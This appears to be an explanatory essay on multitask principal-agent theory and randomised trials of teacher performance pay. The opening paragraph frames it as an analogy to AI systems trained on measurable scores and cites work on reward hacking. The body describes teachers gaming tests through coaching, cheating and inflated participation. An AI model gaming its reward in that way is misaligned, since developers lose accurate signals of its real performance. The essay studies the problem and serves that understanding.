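# Teacher performance pay in India as evidence against strong multitask distortion

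## What multitask theory predicts when only some work is rewarded

Teacher performance pay is a bonus that teachers earn when their pupils' test scores improve. Critics have long argued that teachers will then neglect whatever the tests leave out, and multitask theory, which economists developed in the early 1990s, expresses that worry mathematically. A randomised trial in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, appears to contradict this prediction. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found that when teachers earned bonuses for gains in maths and language, their pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. The finding is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a developer who trains a system to raise a measurable score is in much the same position as an authority that pays teachers by test results. *Incomplete Contracting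 and AI Alignment* (2018) concludes from the teacher example that a narrow focus on the measurable task may harm the unmeasurable one, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) summarises the theory as the claim that agents "distort effort toward measurable tasks". The Indian result may contradict the theory itself or only this summary, depending on what the theory assumes.

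### Principals, agents and proxies

The theory concerns a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it with effort the principal cannot fully observe. Here the principal is an education authority and the agent is a teacher. The authority cannot directly see how much a child has learned, so it rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity such as a test score that stands in for learning.

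In most earlier models, the agent had a single task, so a bonus could change only how hard the agent worked. The main argument against a large bonus was risk, because test results vary for reasons outside a teacher's control and a cautious teacher wants higher pay to accept an income that varies with them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), the agent has several tasks, so a bonus also shifts the agent's attention from one task to another.

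"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the American debate over paying teachers by test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and to spend less time on pupils' speaking and writing, in order to drill the basic skills that appear on standardised exams. Factories have a similar problem. A worker on piece rates can raise output by letting quality fall or by mistreating a shared machine.

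### The 1991 model

Suppose a teacher divides effort between two tasks, putting t1 into basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and t2 into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher receives a fixed salary plus a bonus of a1 for each unit of measured performance in basic skills. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus because it can't be measured.

Effort has a private cost to the teacher, C(t1, t2), but Holmström and Milgrom do not suppose that all work is unpleasant. People may enjoy working up to some limit and need a reward only to go beyond it. The teacher therefore puts effort into basic skills until the cost of a little more equals the bonus, and puts effort into higher-order thinking until a little more would start to be a burden. The authority foresees both choices. It sets a1 to maximise the value of the teaching, less the teacher's cost of effort, less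 the compensation that the teacher needs for bearing risk. If the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus is

a1 = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × s1² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

where

- B1 and B2 are the values to the authority of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking;
- C11 and C22 are the rates at which the cost of further effort on each task climbs as the teacher does more of that same task;
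- C12 is the change in the cost of further effort on one task when the teacher does more of the other;
- r is the teacher's aversion to risk;
- s1² is the variance of the error in the test.

The denominator comes from the older theory, in which a noisier test or a more cautious teacher calls for a smaller bonus. The numerator accounts for the second task. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher cuts effort on higher-order thinking by C12/C22 units, so the numerator is the value of the extra basic-skills teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces.

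The best bonus depends on the sign of C12. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the agent (C12 above zero), and complements if it makes it easier (C12 below zero). *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions. Suppose the test has no error, so that the denominator is 1, and both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit. If the tasks do not interact, the best bonus is 1. If they are substitutes and each extra unit of basic-skills effort displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If they are complements and each extra unit adds half a unit of the other, the best bonus rises to 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth on its own. An unmeasured task is therefore not in itself a reason for a weak bonus, and can be a reason for a stronger one.

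When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, a bonus on basic skills lowers the effort that goes into higher-order thinking, compared with no bonus. The bonus may still be the right policy as long as B1 exceeds B2 × C12/C22, because the gain in basic skills then outweighs the loss in higher-order thinking. If B1 is less than B2 × C12/C22, the formula gives a negative bonus, which rewards teachers for low test scores. A teacher could collect that reward simply by letting scores drop, so in practice the best the authority can do is pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly reliable.

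C12 also describes only the teacher's costs, not how children learn. A pupil who reads better may get more out of a science lesson even if the teacher prepares it no better than before. This spillover from rewarded work to an unrewarded outcome belongs in B1, which counts everything that an extra hour of the measured work is worth. An unrewarded outcome can therefore improve while the effort that goes directly into it falls, so a rise in science scores does not prove that teachers' tasks are complements in the sense of the 1991 model.

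### When a fixed wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom are better known for a starker result, which they reach by narrowing the model. They assume that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on any other. They acknowledge that this assumption guarantees some shift of attention away from other tasks whenever the reward for one task rises. The narrower model therefore assumes the shift, and its interesting results concern what follows from it.

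Their Proposition 1 is about a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care, courtesy or good advice. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Under a fixed sum, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours, does not mind how they are split, and so follows the owner's wishes. Both care and punctuality get some attention, and the job has value. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor spends every hour on it, because an hour on care takes the same effort but earns nothing extra. With no care, the job is worth nothing. A penalty for punctuality does no better, since the contractor then gives it no time.

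The proof needs three assumptions, and it fails without any one of them:

- Effort is perfectly substitutable between the tasks. If care and punctuality draw on partly different resources, a small bonus moves some hours and leaves the rest where they were.
- The agent does a fair amount of work with no bonus. Otherwise a fixed wage buys nothing, and a bonus has nothing to crowd out.
- The whole is worthless without the unmeasured task. Otherwise a large enough rise in the measured work can make up for the loss.

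The third is hard to accept for a primary school. A child whose teacher never encourages curiosity misses something, but still benefits from learning to read and do sums. The second is an empirical question, and the answer varies between school systems.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) read the multitask model as a warning against aggressively rewarding easily measured subjects such as mathematics at the expense of social and other skills. He also held that firms generally do best to avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff. That is a judgement about which conditions usually hold in practice, which the model itself does not settle.

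### Good teaching and test coaching

A teacher can neglect an untested subject, but can also raise scores in a tested subject without teaching much of it. The problem here is a measure that picks up the wrong things, and Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract based on a measure other than the principal's own objective will in general fail to produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. Muralidharan and Sundararaman set out their trial with a simple model of this kind. The symbols change their meaning: t1 is now time on good teaching, and t2 is time on coaching for the test, which covers drilling, practice on likely questions and perhaps cheating. Leaving out chance,

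H = f1 × t1 + f2 × t2

P = g1 × t1 + g2 × t2

where H is what the pupil learns and P is the test score. The constants f1 and f2 give the learning that comes from an hour of each activity, and g1 and g2 give the points on the test. The teacher earns a salary plus b for each point of P. The authority cares about H and sees only P.

The harm from the gap between H and P depends on how closely the two formulas align. Gibbons (2009) gives the extreme cases in *Inside Organizations*. If two activities matter and the measure captures only one, a bonus gives the agent no incentive to do the other. If only one activity matters and the measure captures both, the agent also puts effort into the useless one. If the measure captures only the useless activity, the bonus may be worth nothing.

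Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, works through the same model for teachers, and arrives at opposite answers under two assumptions about the teacher's costs. If the cost of coaching is separate from the cost of good teaching, the best bonus is

b = (f1 × g1 + f2 × g2) / (g1² + g2²)

which is above zero whenever good teaching raises both learning and scores and coaching does pupils no actual harm. Coaching then comes on top of good teaching and does not replace it. Neal warns that this cheerful result depends on the separate costs. Teachers and pupils have limited time and energy, so it is at least as natural to let an hour of coaching take the place of an hour of teaching.

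That second version depends heavily on an effort norm, N, which is the number of hours a teacher works without a bonus, out of habit, training or professional pride. Neal assumes that without a bonus teachers spend all N hours on good teaching, because they have their pupils' interests at heart. If coaching yields more points per hour than teaching does (g2 above g1), any bonus moves every hour into coaching. It also raises total hours from N to a larger number, T. Learning changes from f1 × N to f2 × T, so it rises only if the proportional growth in hours (T/N) is greater than the advantage of good teaching over coaching (f1/f2).

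An example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose an hour of good teaching produces 1 unit of learning and an hour of coaching produces half a unit, so f1/f2 is 2. Suppose also that an hour of good teaching raises the test score by half a point and an hour of coaching raises it by 1 point.

| | Teacher with a weak norm | Teacher with a strong norm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without a bonus, all good teaching | 2 | 5 |
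| Hours with a bonus, all coaching | 5 | 6 |
| Learning | rises from 2 to 2.5 | falls from 5 to 3 |
| Test score | rises from 1 to 5 | rises from 2.5 to 6 |

The weak-norm teacher's total effort rises by a factor of 2.5, which is more than 2, so the pupils learn more, but the strong-norm teacher's effort rises by a factor of only 1.2, and those pupils learn less. Even if a larger bonus drew three extra hours from the strong-norm teacher as well, learning would be 4, still below the original 5. Scores on the rewarded test rise steeply in both classrooms, so an authority that looked only at those scores could not tell the two cases apart.

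The example counts only learning. Neal's standard also deducts the burden of the extra hours on the teacher, so a bonus can raise learning and still fail it. The all-or-nothing switch to coaching comes from assuming perfect substitution, and real teachers presumably mix coaching with other teaching. The dependence on N does not require that assumption, though. In a 2016 essay for Education Next, Neal illustrated this with three weeks of test preparation each spring. The preparation displaces the teaching that would otherwise have filled those weeks, and that loss is large in a school with strong professional norms and small in a school where little good teaching goes on.

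Muralidharan and Sundararaman apply Neal's point about weak norms to India. They cite a national survey by Kremer and colleagues (2005), which found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half engaged in teaching, so N may be low. They also suspect that f1/f2 is close to 1 in India, because exams are so central to schooling there that good teaching and exam preparation may look much alike. There is also some evidence that frequent testing helps pupils retain even material that the tests do not cover. Their evidence for a low norm is fairly direct, but they give only reasons for their view of the ratio and do not estimate it.

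### Strong and weak distortion

People who cite multitask theory often confuse two claims about unrewarded outcomes. Strong distortion means that rewarding a measured outcome makes an unrewarded outcome worse than it would be with no reward. Weak distortion means that the unrewarded outcome does not fall, but the agent divides effort less well than possible, or the measured gain overstates the real one. In the table, distortion is strong for the strong-norm teacher's pupils, who learn less than they would have without the bonus. It is weak for the weak-norm teacher's pupils, who learn a little more, although their scores suggest that they learn five times as much.

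Either kind of effect can occur on two margins. The first is between subjects, as when a teacher with a bonus for maths takes time from science. The second is within a subject, between real learning and test coaching. A good result on one margin does not guarantee a good result on the other, since a school might keep up its science teaching and still fill its maths lessons with drill. Effects on curiosity and creative thinking, which opponents of test-based pay in 1991 feared teachers would neglect, are even harder to check because a science exam may fail to measure them just as a maths exam does.

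A randomised trial is well suited to detecting strong distortion. Schools without the bonus show how students would have scored in science without it, so lower science scores in the bonus schools would indicate strong distortion. Weak distortion between subjects is harder to detect, because the relevant comparison is with schools that divide the same effort better, and the trial may not include any. To detect weak distortion within a subject, researchers need questions that teachers could not have anticipated when coaching students.

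Theory alone does not settle whether a given bonus will help or harm learning. If the bonus rewards maths and reading but not science, there is reason to expect worse science results when the subjects compete for the teacher's effort, better maths and reading do little for science, and the teacher was already putting real work into science. Within a subject, there is reason to expect a loss of learning when good teaching is much more productive than coaching and the bonus adds little to total effort. Few of these conditions hold in a school where teachers are often absent and learning in one subject helps with another, so the theory is compatible with better results there in subjects that earn no bonus.

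## The Andhra Pradesh trial and what it found

When the trial began in 2005, teachers in the government primary schools of rural Andhra Pradesh had plenty of room to work harder. A national survey by Kremer and colleagues found about one in four teachers absent, and the rate in Andhra Pradesh was similar. During the trial, field staff making unannounced visits to schools with no bonus found 23% of teachers absent and 43% actively teaching. Pay depended mostly on rank and experience, and teachers risked almost nothing by being absent. Only one of about 3,000 government schools in the national survey had a head teacher who had ever fired anyone for it. Pupils were learning little, with the average pupil getting about 18% of the marks in maths and 35% in Telugu, the local language, in the first round of tests.

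A typical school had about 80 pupils and three teachers for five grades. One teacher usually taught a grade every subject, and often taught more than one grade at once. A teacher who wanted to raise maths scores could therefore move an hour from science to maths without asking anybody, so strong distortion between subjects had a fair chance to appear. If each subject had a separate teacher, such a shift would be much harder, and steady science scores would be weak evidence about multitask theory.

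### The bonus and its safeguards

The Azim Premji Foundation, an Indian non-profit, ran the scheme on behalf of the state government. Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared 300 government schools, of which 100 had individual bonuses, 100 had group bonuses and 100 were controls. They drew the schools at random from five districts and assigned the bonuses by lottery within each subdistrict, so the sample represents ordinary village schools rather than volunteers. All 300 schools received the same tests, feedback reports and visits.

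Teachers earned Rs. 500 for each percentage point by which their pupils' average score in maths and language rose. In the first year, they had to clear a minimum gain of 5 points:

bonus = Rs. 500 × (gain − 5), or nothing if the gain was 5 points or less.

The deduction allowed for what pupils had forgotten over the summer holiday just before the first tests. The researchers dropped it in the second year because both sets of scores now came from the same time of year. A class whose score rose from 30% to 42% would have earned its teacher Rs. 3,500 in the first year and Rs. 6,000 in the second. Individual bonuses were based on the gain of the teacher's own pupils, while group bonuses were based on the school's average gain and were the same for every teacher there. The researchers expected the average bonus to be about 3% of a teacher's annual pay.

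They also tried to close off the best-known ways of gaming such a scheme:

- There was no pass mark. Every pupil's gain counted towards the average, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils just below a cut-off.
- A pupil who took the first test but missed the final one lowered the average. No pupil who did sit the final test could lower it by more than an absent one, so a teacher could not profit by keeping weak pupils away.
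- Each year's final score became the next year's starting point, but a class whose scores fell kept its old, higher target. Teachers could not make the next bonus easier by having a bad year.
- Outside teams ran the tests, checked each pupil's identity, kept teachers out of the room and marked the papers at a central site the same day. As Muralidharan and Sundararaman explained in their 2009 working paper, schools knew only that the testers would come at some point within a two-week window.

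The testers still caught two cases of cheating in the second year, one in a single classroom and one across a whole school. The researchers withheld those bonuses and excluded both cases from their analysis. Testing with this level of security cost about Rs. 5,000 per school each year, compared with Rs. 10,000 for the individual bonuses and Rs. 6,000 for the group bonuses. On the trial's project page, Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn that a wider scheme may not be feasible until the authorities can measure learning independently. The results therefore apply to a small bonus with strong safeguards. A larger bonus, or one based on tests marked by the teachers, could have worse results.

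### Scores after two years

After two years, pupils in bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations (SD) higher in maths and 0.17 SD higher in language than pupils in control schools. The SD measures how widely pupils' scores vary, and a gain of 0.2 SD moves an average pupil up about 8 percentile points. Pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 SD on average. In 200 other schools, the same project spent similar or larger sums on an extra teacher or on classroom materials, and scores rose by only 0.09 SD.

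Science and social studies did not count toward the bonus. Schools teach them only from grade 3, so only pupils in grades 3 to 5 took these tests. After two years, pupils in bonus schools were ahead by 0.11 SD in science and 0.18 SD in social studies. The 95% confidence interval for science runs from about 0.03 to 0.20 SD, so the bonus is unlikely to have lowered science scores.

The first-year results are especially useful because schools learned about the science and social studies tests just a week beforehand, and the researchers told them that the scores would be used only for research. So for almost the whole year, teachers had no reason to protect their pupils' science scores. Pupils in bonus schools still finished that year 0.11 SD ahead in science and 0.14 SD ahead in social studies. In the second year, schools expected the extra tests but knew that no money depended on them.

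By the end of the second year, about a fifth of the original pupils were no longer taking the tests. Their share and their average starting scores were similar in all three groups of schools, so selective dropout probably does not explain the gains.

The two kinds of bonus had different effects:

| Subject | Counted towards the bonus | All bonus schools | Individual bonuses | Group bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
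| Maths | yes | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Language | yes | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Science | no | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Social studies | no | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

*Gains over control schools after two years, in SD. The split by type of bonus for science and social studies comes from the 2009 working paper, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones.*

Science scores rose more under individual bonuses than under group bonuses. If the bonus had been pulling teachers away from science, science should have done worst under individual bonuses, where the incentive was strongest. A teacher with an individual bonus was paid for the whole of a class's improvement, while in a group-bonus school that improvement was averaged with the other teachers' results. In group-bonus schools, the science gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data are also consistent with a loss of up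 to about 0.07 SD. Maths and language scores also rose less in those schools, so there may have been less improvement to carry over into science.

### Learning or coaching

Higher scores in maths and language could still have come from coaching for the test. Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for signs of this by comparing scores on different kinds of question.

Some questions had appeared in an earlier test in the project, so teachers could have drilled pupils on them. In the second year, pupils in control schools scored 42% on these repeated questions and 33% on new ones. Pupils in bonus schools scored 4.3 percentage points higher on the repeated questions and 3.9 points higher on the new ones. If drilling on old questions had produced most of the gain, the advantage on new questions should have been much smaller.

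Test technique raises scores more easily on multiple-choice questions than on questions that need a written answer. In the second year, bonus schools had an advantage of 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.7 points on the rest. Only one of six such comparisons across subjects and years showed a statistically significant difference. In second-year language, the advantage was 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 points on the others, which suggests that technique accounted for some of that gain.

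They also had a testing company write two kinds of question about the same skills. Mechanical questions follow the format of the textbook exercises, while conceptual ones test the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. For example, 43% of children could multiply 34 by 5 in the usual layout, but only 8% could fill in the blank in 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × __, although the arithmetic is easier. In the 2009 working paper, Muralidharan and Sundararaman estimated second-year gains of 0.17 SD on mechanical questions and 0.18 SD on conceptual ones.

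Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that rote drilling explains most of the gain. They are worse at detecting general exam skills, such as pacing or attempting every question, because these would help with all types of question and in every subject. According to the working paper, such skills could also explain part of the rise in science and social studies.

Before the results came out, 64% of teachers in bonus schools told interviewers that they had done some special preparation for the tests, compared with 32% in control schools. Without prompting, 30% mentioned practice tests (14% in control schools), 47% extra classwork (23%) and 16% extra classes outside school hours (5%). Teachers may exaggerate in interviews, but pupils tended to improve more if their teachers reported extra classes or practice tests.

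However, observers who sat at the back of classrooms for 20 to 30 minutes at a time found no significant difference between bonus and control schools in teacher attendance or in any of the teaching activities they recorded. The visits took place during school hours and ended in February, so observers would have missed classes after school and practice tests in March. They also recorded whether an activity took place, but not how well or how energetically the teacher did it. The researchers conclude that the bonus did not bring more teachers to school but probably made those who came work harder. Maths classes held after school take no time from science lessons, which may help to explain why science did not suffer.

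### How the non-incentive subjects improved

Science scores could have risen because teachers put more effort into science lessons, or because better reading and maths helped students in science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tried to separate these explanations with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed.

They first predicted each pupil's maths and language scores from the pupil's earlier scores and background, using the patterns in control schools. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. What remained was the pupil's extra progress, which was larger on average in bonus schools because the bonus had raised maths and language scores there. Finally, they used both parts to explain the science score. Leaving out chance and some smaller terms,

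S = k1 × M0 + k2 × L0 + k3 × M1 + k4 × L1 + d × B

where

- S is the pupil's score in science (or in social studies);
- M0 and L0 are the predicted scores in maths and language;
- M1 and L1 are the extra progress in maths and language;
- B is 1 in a bonus school and 0 in a control school.

The number d is the difference in science scores between pupils in bonus and control schools who did equally well in maths and language. (The full regression also lets k3 and k4 differ between the two kinds of school, so strictly d applies to pupils who scored exactly as predicted.) It should be above zero if teachers in bonus schools improved their science teaching for its own sake, and below zero if they neglected science.

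| | Science, year 1 | Social studies, year 1 | Science, year 2 | Social studies, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra progress in maths (k3) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Extra progress in language (k4) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Bonus school (d) | −0.010 | 0.011 | −0.054 | 0.009 |

Pupils who made extra progress in maths and language also did better in science and social studies, and the link with language was usually stronger. Once the regression accounts for that progress, the bonus itself explains almost nothing more. The researchers infer that better maths, and especially better reading, carried over to the other subjects. A rough calculation supports this inference. Multiplying the second-year gains of 0.27 SD in maths and 0.17 SD in language by the figures in the table gives an expected science gain of about 0.13 SD, close to the actual 0.11 SD.

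The regression is weaker evidence than the comparison of average scores. The lottery made bonus and control schools alike at the start, so a later difference in their science scores is due to the bonus, apart from chance. The regression compares pupils who made equal progress in maths and language, but the bonus itself changed that progress. A control-school pupil who matched a bonus-school pupil's progress without the bonus may have had more ability or more support at home, which would also raise the control-school pupil's science score. So d could be negative even if teachers treated science the same in both schools.

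Errors in the tests bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because noise in the maths scores weakens the measured link between maths and science. The regression may then attribute some of the carry-over to the bonus, making d too high. The net direction of the bias is unclear. In the working paper, Muralidharan and Sundararaman raised the same basic problem about another calculation, which adjusted for scores from after the bonuses had started. They said its result was "not an experimental estimate".

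The second-year science figure of −0.054 is consistent with a small shift of effort out of science. Pupils did better in science than they would have without the bonus, but not as well as their progress in maths and language would suggest. If such a shift explained the whole figure, science would otherwise have gained about 0.17 SD instead of 0.11, which would be weak distortion. However, the figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the other three estimates of d are close to zero. If the true value were zero in all four cases and the estimates were independent, at least one would reach that level about a third of the time.

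The published article concludes that bonus schools did nothing different in the non-incentive subjects. The working paper more cautiously notes that the results "do not imply that no diversion of teacher effort" took place. The cautious reading fits the regression better, because science scores rose but the trial cannot show whether teachers gave science lessons slightly less attention.

### Results after five years

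Two years may be too short for teachers to learn how to exploit a bonus, or for neglect of a subject to show. The working paper *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2012) reports five years of results from the trial. Bonuses continued throughout in 50 schools of each type. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.54 SD higher than control pupils in maths, 0.35 SD higher in language, 0.52 SD higher in science and 0.30 SD higher in social studies.

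The gain in science grew to almost the same size as the gain in maths. It should have shrunk or reversed if teachers had gradually learned to neglect science. It was also about twice what the second-year regression would predict from the progress in maths and language, although that regression may not apply to effects that build up over five years. The larger gain may have occurred because better reading helps more in the higher grades, or because teachers under individual bonuses also improved their science teaching.

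Group bonuses did less well than individual ones. After the first year, pupils in group-bonus schools outscored control pupils only on repeated questions, which is what coaching on old papers would produce. The two-year comparison of repeated and new questions combined group-bonus and individual-bonus schools, so it could have hidden this pattern. Weak distortion within the rewarded subjects is therefore a more serious concern for group bonuses than for individual ones.

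The gains faded where bonuses stopped. This is not strong evidence that teachers had coached pupils just enough to pass the next test, because the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade once the programmes end.

The five-year figures are less secure than the two-year ones because they come from a single cohort and half as many schools of each type. The follow-up also seems to have remained a working paper, since Muralidharan and Sundararaman's project page lists only the 2011 article as a publication. The most serious weakness is that more than half of the cohort's pupils had dropped out of the data by the end. If weaker pupils left bonus schools more often than control schools, the gains would look larger than they were.

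## When rewarding test scores harms other outcomes and when it does not

Several conditions in the Andhra Pradesh trial favoured a good result. Teachers had effort to spare, outside testers made cheating hard, the bonus was small, and the unrewarded subjects drew on the same reading and arithmetic that earned the bonus. Schemes in Kenya, Pakistan and the United States lacked some of these conditions, and several had worse results. These schemes differ from the Indian one in many ways, so most comparisons can only suggest which conditions matter.

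### Spare effort and narrow gains in Kenya

Evidence from rural western Kenya suggests that slack among teachers is not enough to make a bonus work. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools there that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. Teachers were absent about 20% of the time, close to the Indian rate, and observers found 27% missing from their classrooms. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 randomly selected schools if their school had the best or most improved results on the district's government exams. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary.

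All the exam subjects counted towards the prizes, so the trial cannot show whether teachers neglect an unrewarded subject. It does test whether teachers improved pupils' learning or just coached them for the exams, because the charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year, pupils in prize schools scored 0.14 SD higher than other pupils on the government exams but 0.02 SD lower on the charity's exams in English and maths. The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to +0.11, and the difference between the two results is not statistically significant either.

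Other evidence makes coaching the more likely explanation. Head teachers in prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers did not come to school more often, set more homework or teach very differently. Almost all the government exams were multiple-choice, and teachers at the preparation sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. On the harder part of the charity's English test, pupils in prize schools scored 3.6 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points higher on fill-in-the-blank questions. Glewwe and colleagues also report a simple regression in which preparation sessions raised scores much more than teacher attendance did. In terms of Neal's model, an hour of coaching probably raised scores more than an hour of good teaching.

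The Kenyan gains therefore mostly did not reflect real learning, but the researchers found no sign that anything else got worse, so the distortion was weak. Teachers' spare time may help explain this, since they held the preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, when the sessions displaced few lessons.

Gains were broader in India than in Kenya despite similar slack among teachers, possibly because the rewards differed. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a modest reward for a whole school's average prompts low-effort actions that raise the score, while a stronger reward for each teacher's own results may make real teaching worthwhile. A typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, so one teacher's extra work barely changed the average. The later Indian follow-up gives this idea some support. After the first year, pupils in group-bonus schools outscored control pupils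 only on repeated questions.

Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that exam technique may explain some of the Indian gains in unrewarded subjects. The gains on written answers make this less likely but do not rule it out.

### Easy ways to raise the measure

The Kenyan scheme also shows how an apparently sensible safeguard can become the easiest route to a reward. To stop teachers from discouraging weak pupils, the charity gave a low mark to any pupil who missed the government exam. The mark was 0 in English and 15 in each of the other six subjects, an average of 12.9. A school's score was therefore

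school score = p × T + (1 − p) × 12.9

where

- p is the share of pupils who took the exam;
- T is their average mark.

The average mark was 38 out of 100, so persuading one more pupil of average ability to take the exam added about 25 marks to the total, even if that pupil had learned nothing extra. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which raised the school score by about 1.8 marks. Pupils who took the exam also improved by about 1.7 marks, but only 59% of pupils took it, so this added 1.0 mark to the school score. Nearly two-thirds of the gain in the rewarded score therefore came from higher participation. The dropout rate, which the safeguard was partly meant to reduce, did not change.

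A government scheme in the Pakistani province of Punjab had a similar outcome. In *Teacher Performance Pay: Experimental Evidence from Pakistan*, Barrera-Osorio and Raju (2017) report a randomised trial in the 600 public primary schools with the lowest exam scores in the province. The yearly cash bonus depended on the change in a school's average score, the change in its enrolment and the share of pupils who took the exam. More pupils took the exam in the second and third years, and first-grade enrolment rose in the third, but exam scores did not rise in any year. They suspect weaknesses in the design of the bonus or in the official data. Because the bonus did not raise scores, the trial is poor evidence about whether higher scores come at the expense of other learning.

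Some teachers and schools in the United States used less innocent methods to raise scores. Glewwe and colleagues summarise Jacob's 2005 study of a Chicago policy that held back low-scoring pupils and put their schools on probation. Scores rose most for the skills that the high-stakes exam tested, and some schools raised their results by placing more pupils in special education. Jacob and Levitt estimated in 2003 that 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary teachers helped pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the high-stakes tests began. In Kentucky, Koretz estimated that scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 SD on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test.

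These cases support the use of the safeguards in the Indian trial, but they do not show how much each one contributed. The Kenyan exams had outside monitors, and the researchers found only one school where teachers colluded with the monitors to help pupils cheat. Even with honest marking, scores rose without matching gains in learning, because preparation sessions and higher exam participation were both within the rules.

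### Is science too close to maths and reading?

The main objection to generalizing from the Andhra Pradesh trial is that its unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, resemble the rewarded ones and can be tested with the same kind of written exam. Opponents of test-based pay worried mainly about curiosity and creative thinking, which the trial did not measure.

The gains on conceptual questions and the late announcement of the first-year science tests are a partial answer, because both make it more likely that pupils learned something real. But a pupil can understand multiplication well and still lose interest in school, and science depends on reading regardless of when the tests were announced.

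The objection therefore limits the result but does not overturn it. The trial does not show whether a bonus would harm outcomes that better reading and maths do little to improve. Researchers need to measure such outcomes to find out.

### Curiosity and enjoyment of school in Pakistan

A trial in a large chain of Pakistani private schools comes closest. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared three ways of setting teachers' raises across 234 schools, which they assigned at random:

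- a flat raise of 5% for everyone;
- a raise of 0% to 10% that depended on pupils' progress in tests;
- a raise of 0% to 10% that depended on a rating by the teacher's manager, usually the principal or vice-principal.

The last two schemes ranked teachers within each school and gave the same spread of raises. They differed only in how they measured performance, so comparing them isolates the effect of the measure unusually well. The Indian trial lacked a comparison group that could reveal weak distortion, and the schools with manager-rated pay come close to being one.

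After a year, test scores in both groups were 0.09 SD higher than under the flat raise. Test-based pay also raised scores by 0.12 SD on questions from outside exams, which teachers could not have drilled.

The researchers then surveyed pupils about their love of learning, ethical behaviour, interest in the wider world, inquisitiveness and whether they wanted to change schools. The table compares test-based pay with each alternative. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero.

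| Outcome | Effect of test-based pay compared with a flat raise (SD) | p-value | p-value for the comparison with manager-rated pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall socio-emotional index | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Love of learning | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Inquisitiveness | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Wanting to change schools | +0.09 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |

The evidence for strong distortion is weak. The overall index fell relative to the flat raise, but the difference could easily be chance, and inquisitiveness, the survey's closest measure of curiosity, hardly changed. Pupils whose teachers received test-based pay may have liked school a little less. Andrabi and Brown's introduction reports "a significant decrease in love of learning", which overstates the result of the comparison with the flat raise.

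The case for weak distortion is stronger. Pay based on managers' ratings produced the same test scores as pay based on tests, but with a socio-emotional index about 0.05 SD higher and clearly fewer pupils who wanted to leave. Teachers under test-based pay thus seem to have divided their effort less well than they could have.

Videos of lessons suggest how rewarding test scores can harm other outcomes. Teachers under test-based pay spent about 0.7 minutes of each 20-minute observation on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes under the flat raise. This was five times as much, but still less than 4% of the observed time. Their lessons also involved pupils less, and the researchers saw more yelling and other harsh discipline. A change in classroom mood could affect how pupils feel about school even if the timetable stays the same.

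Manager-rated pay also rewarded test scores. When managers rated imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' test progress twice as much weight as attendance or classroom discipline. Where managers had set more test-based goals before the trial, manager-rated pay raised test scores more and seemed to lower the socio-emotional index, although the second effect is significant only at the 10% level. Manager-rated pay had no detectable effect on test scores under the 20% of managers whom teachers considered least accurate.

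The survey is still a limited test of what critics feared. Pupils rated themselves, the inquisitiveness score came from only two statements, and none of the questions measured creative thinking. The chain served well-off families, so its pupils and teachers had little in common with those in village schools.

### Tenure and short-term losses in New York

The clearest losses in unrewarded outcomes were in New York City, where the reward was job security. Before the 2009–10 school year, nearly all the city's teachers received tenure after three years. The city then began to consider value-added in tenure decisions. Value-added is an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores beyond what their earlier results predict. The share of teachers receiving tenure fell by 30 percentage points.

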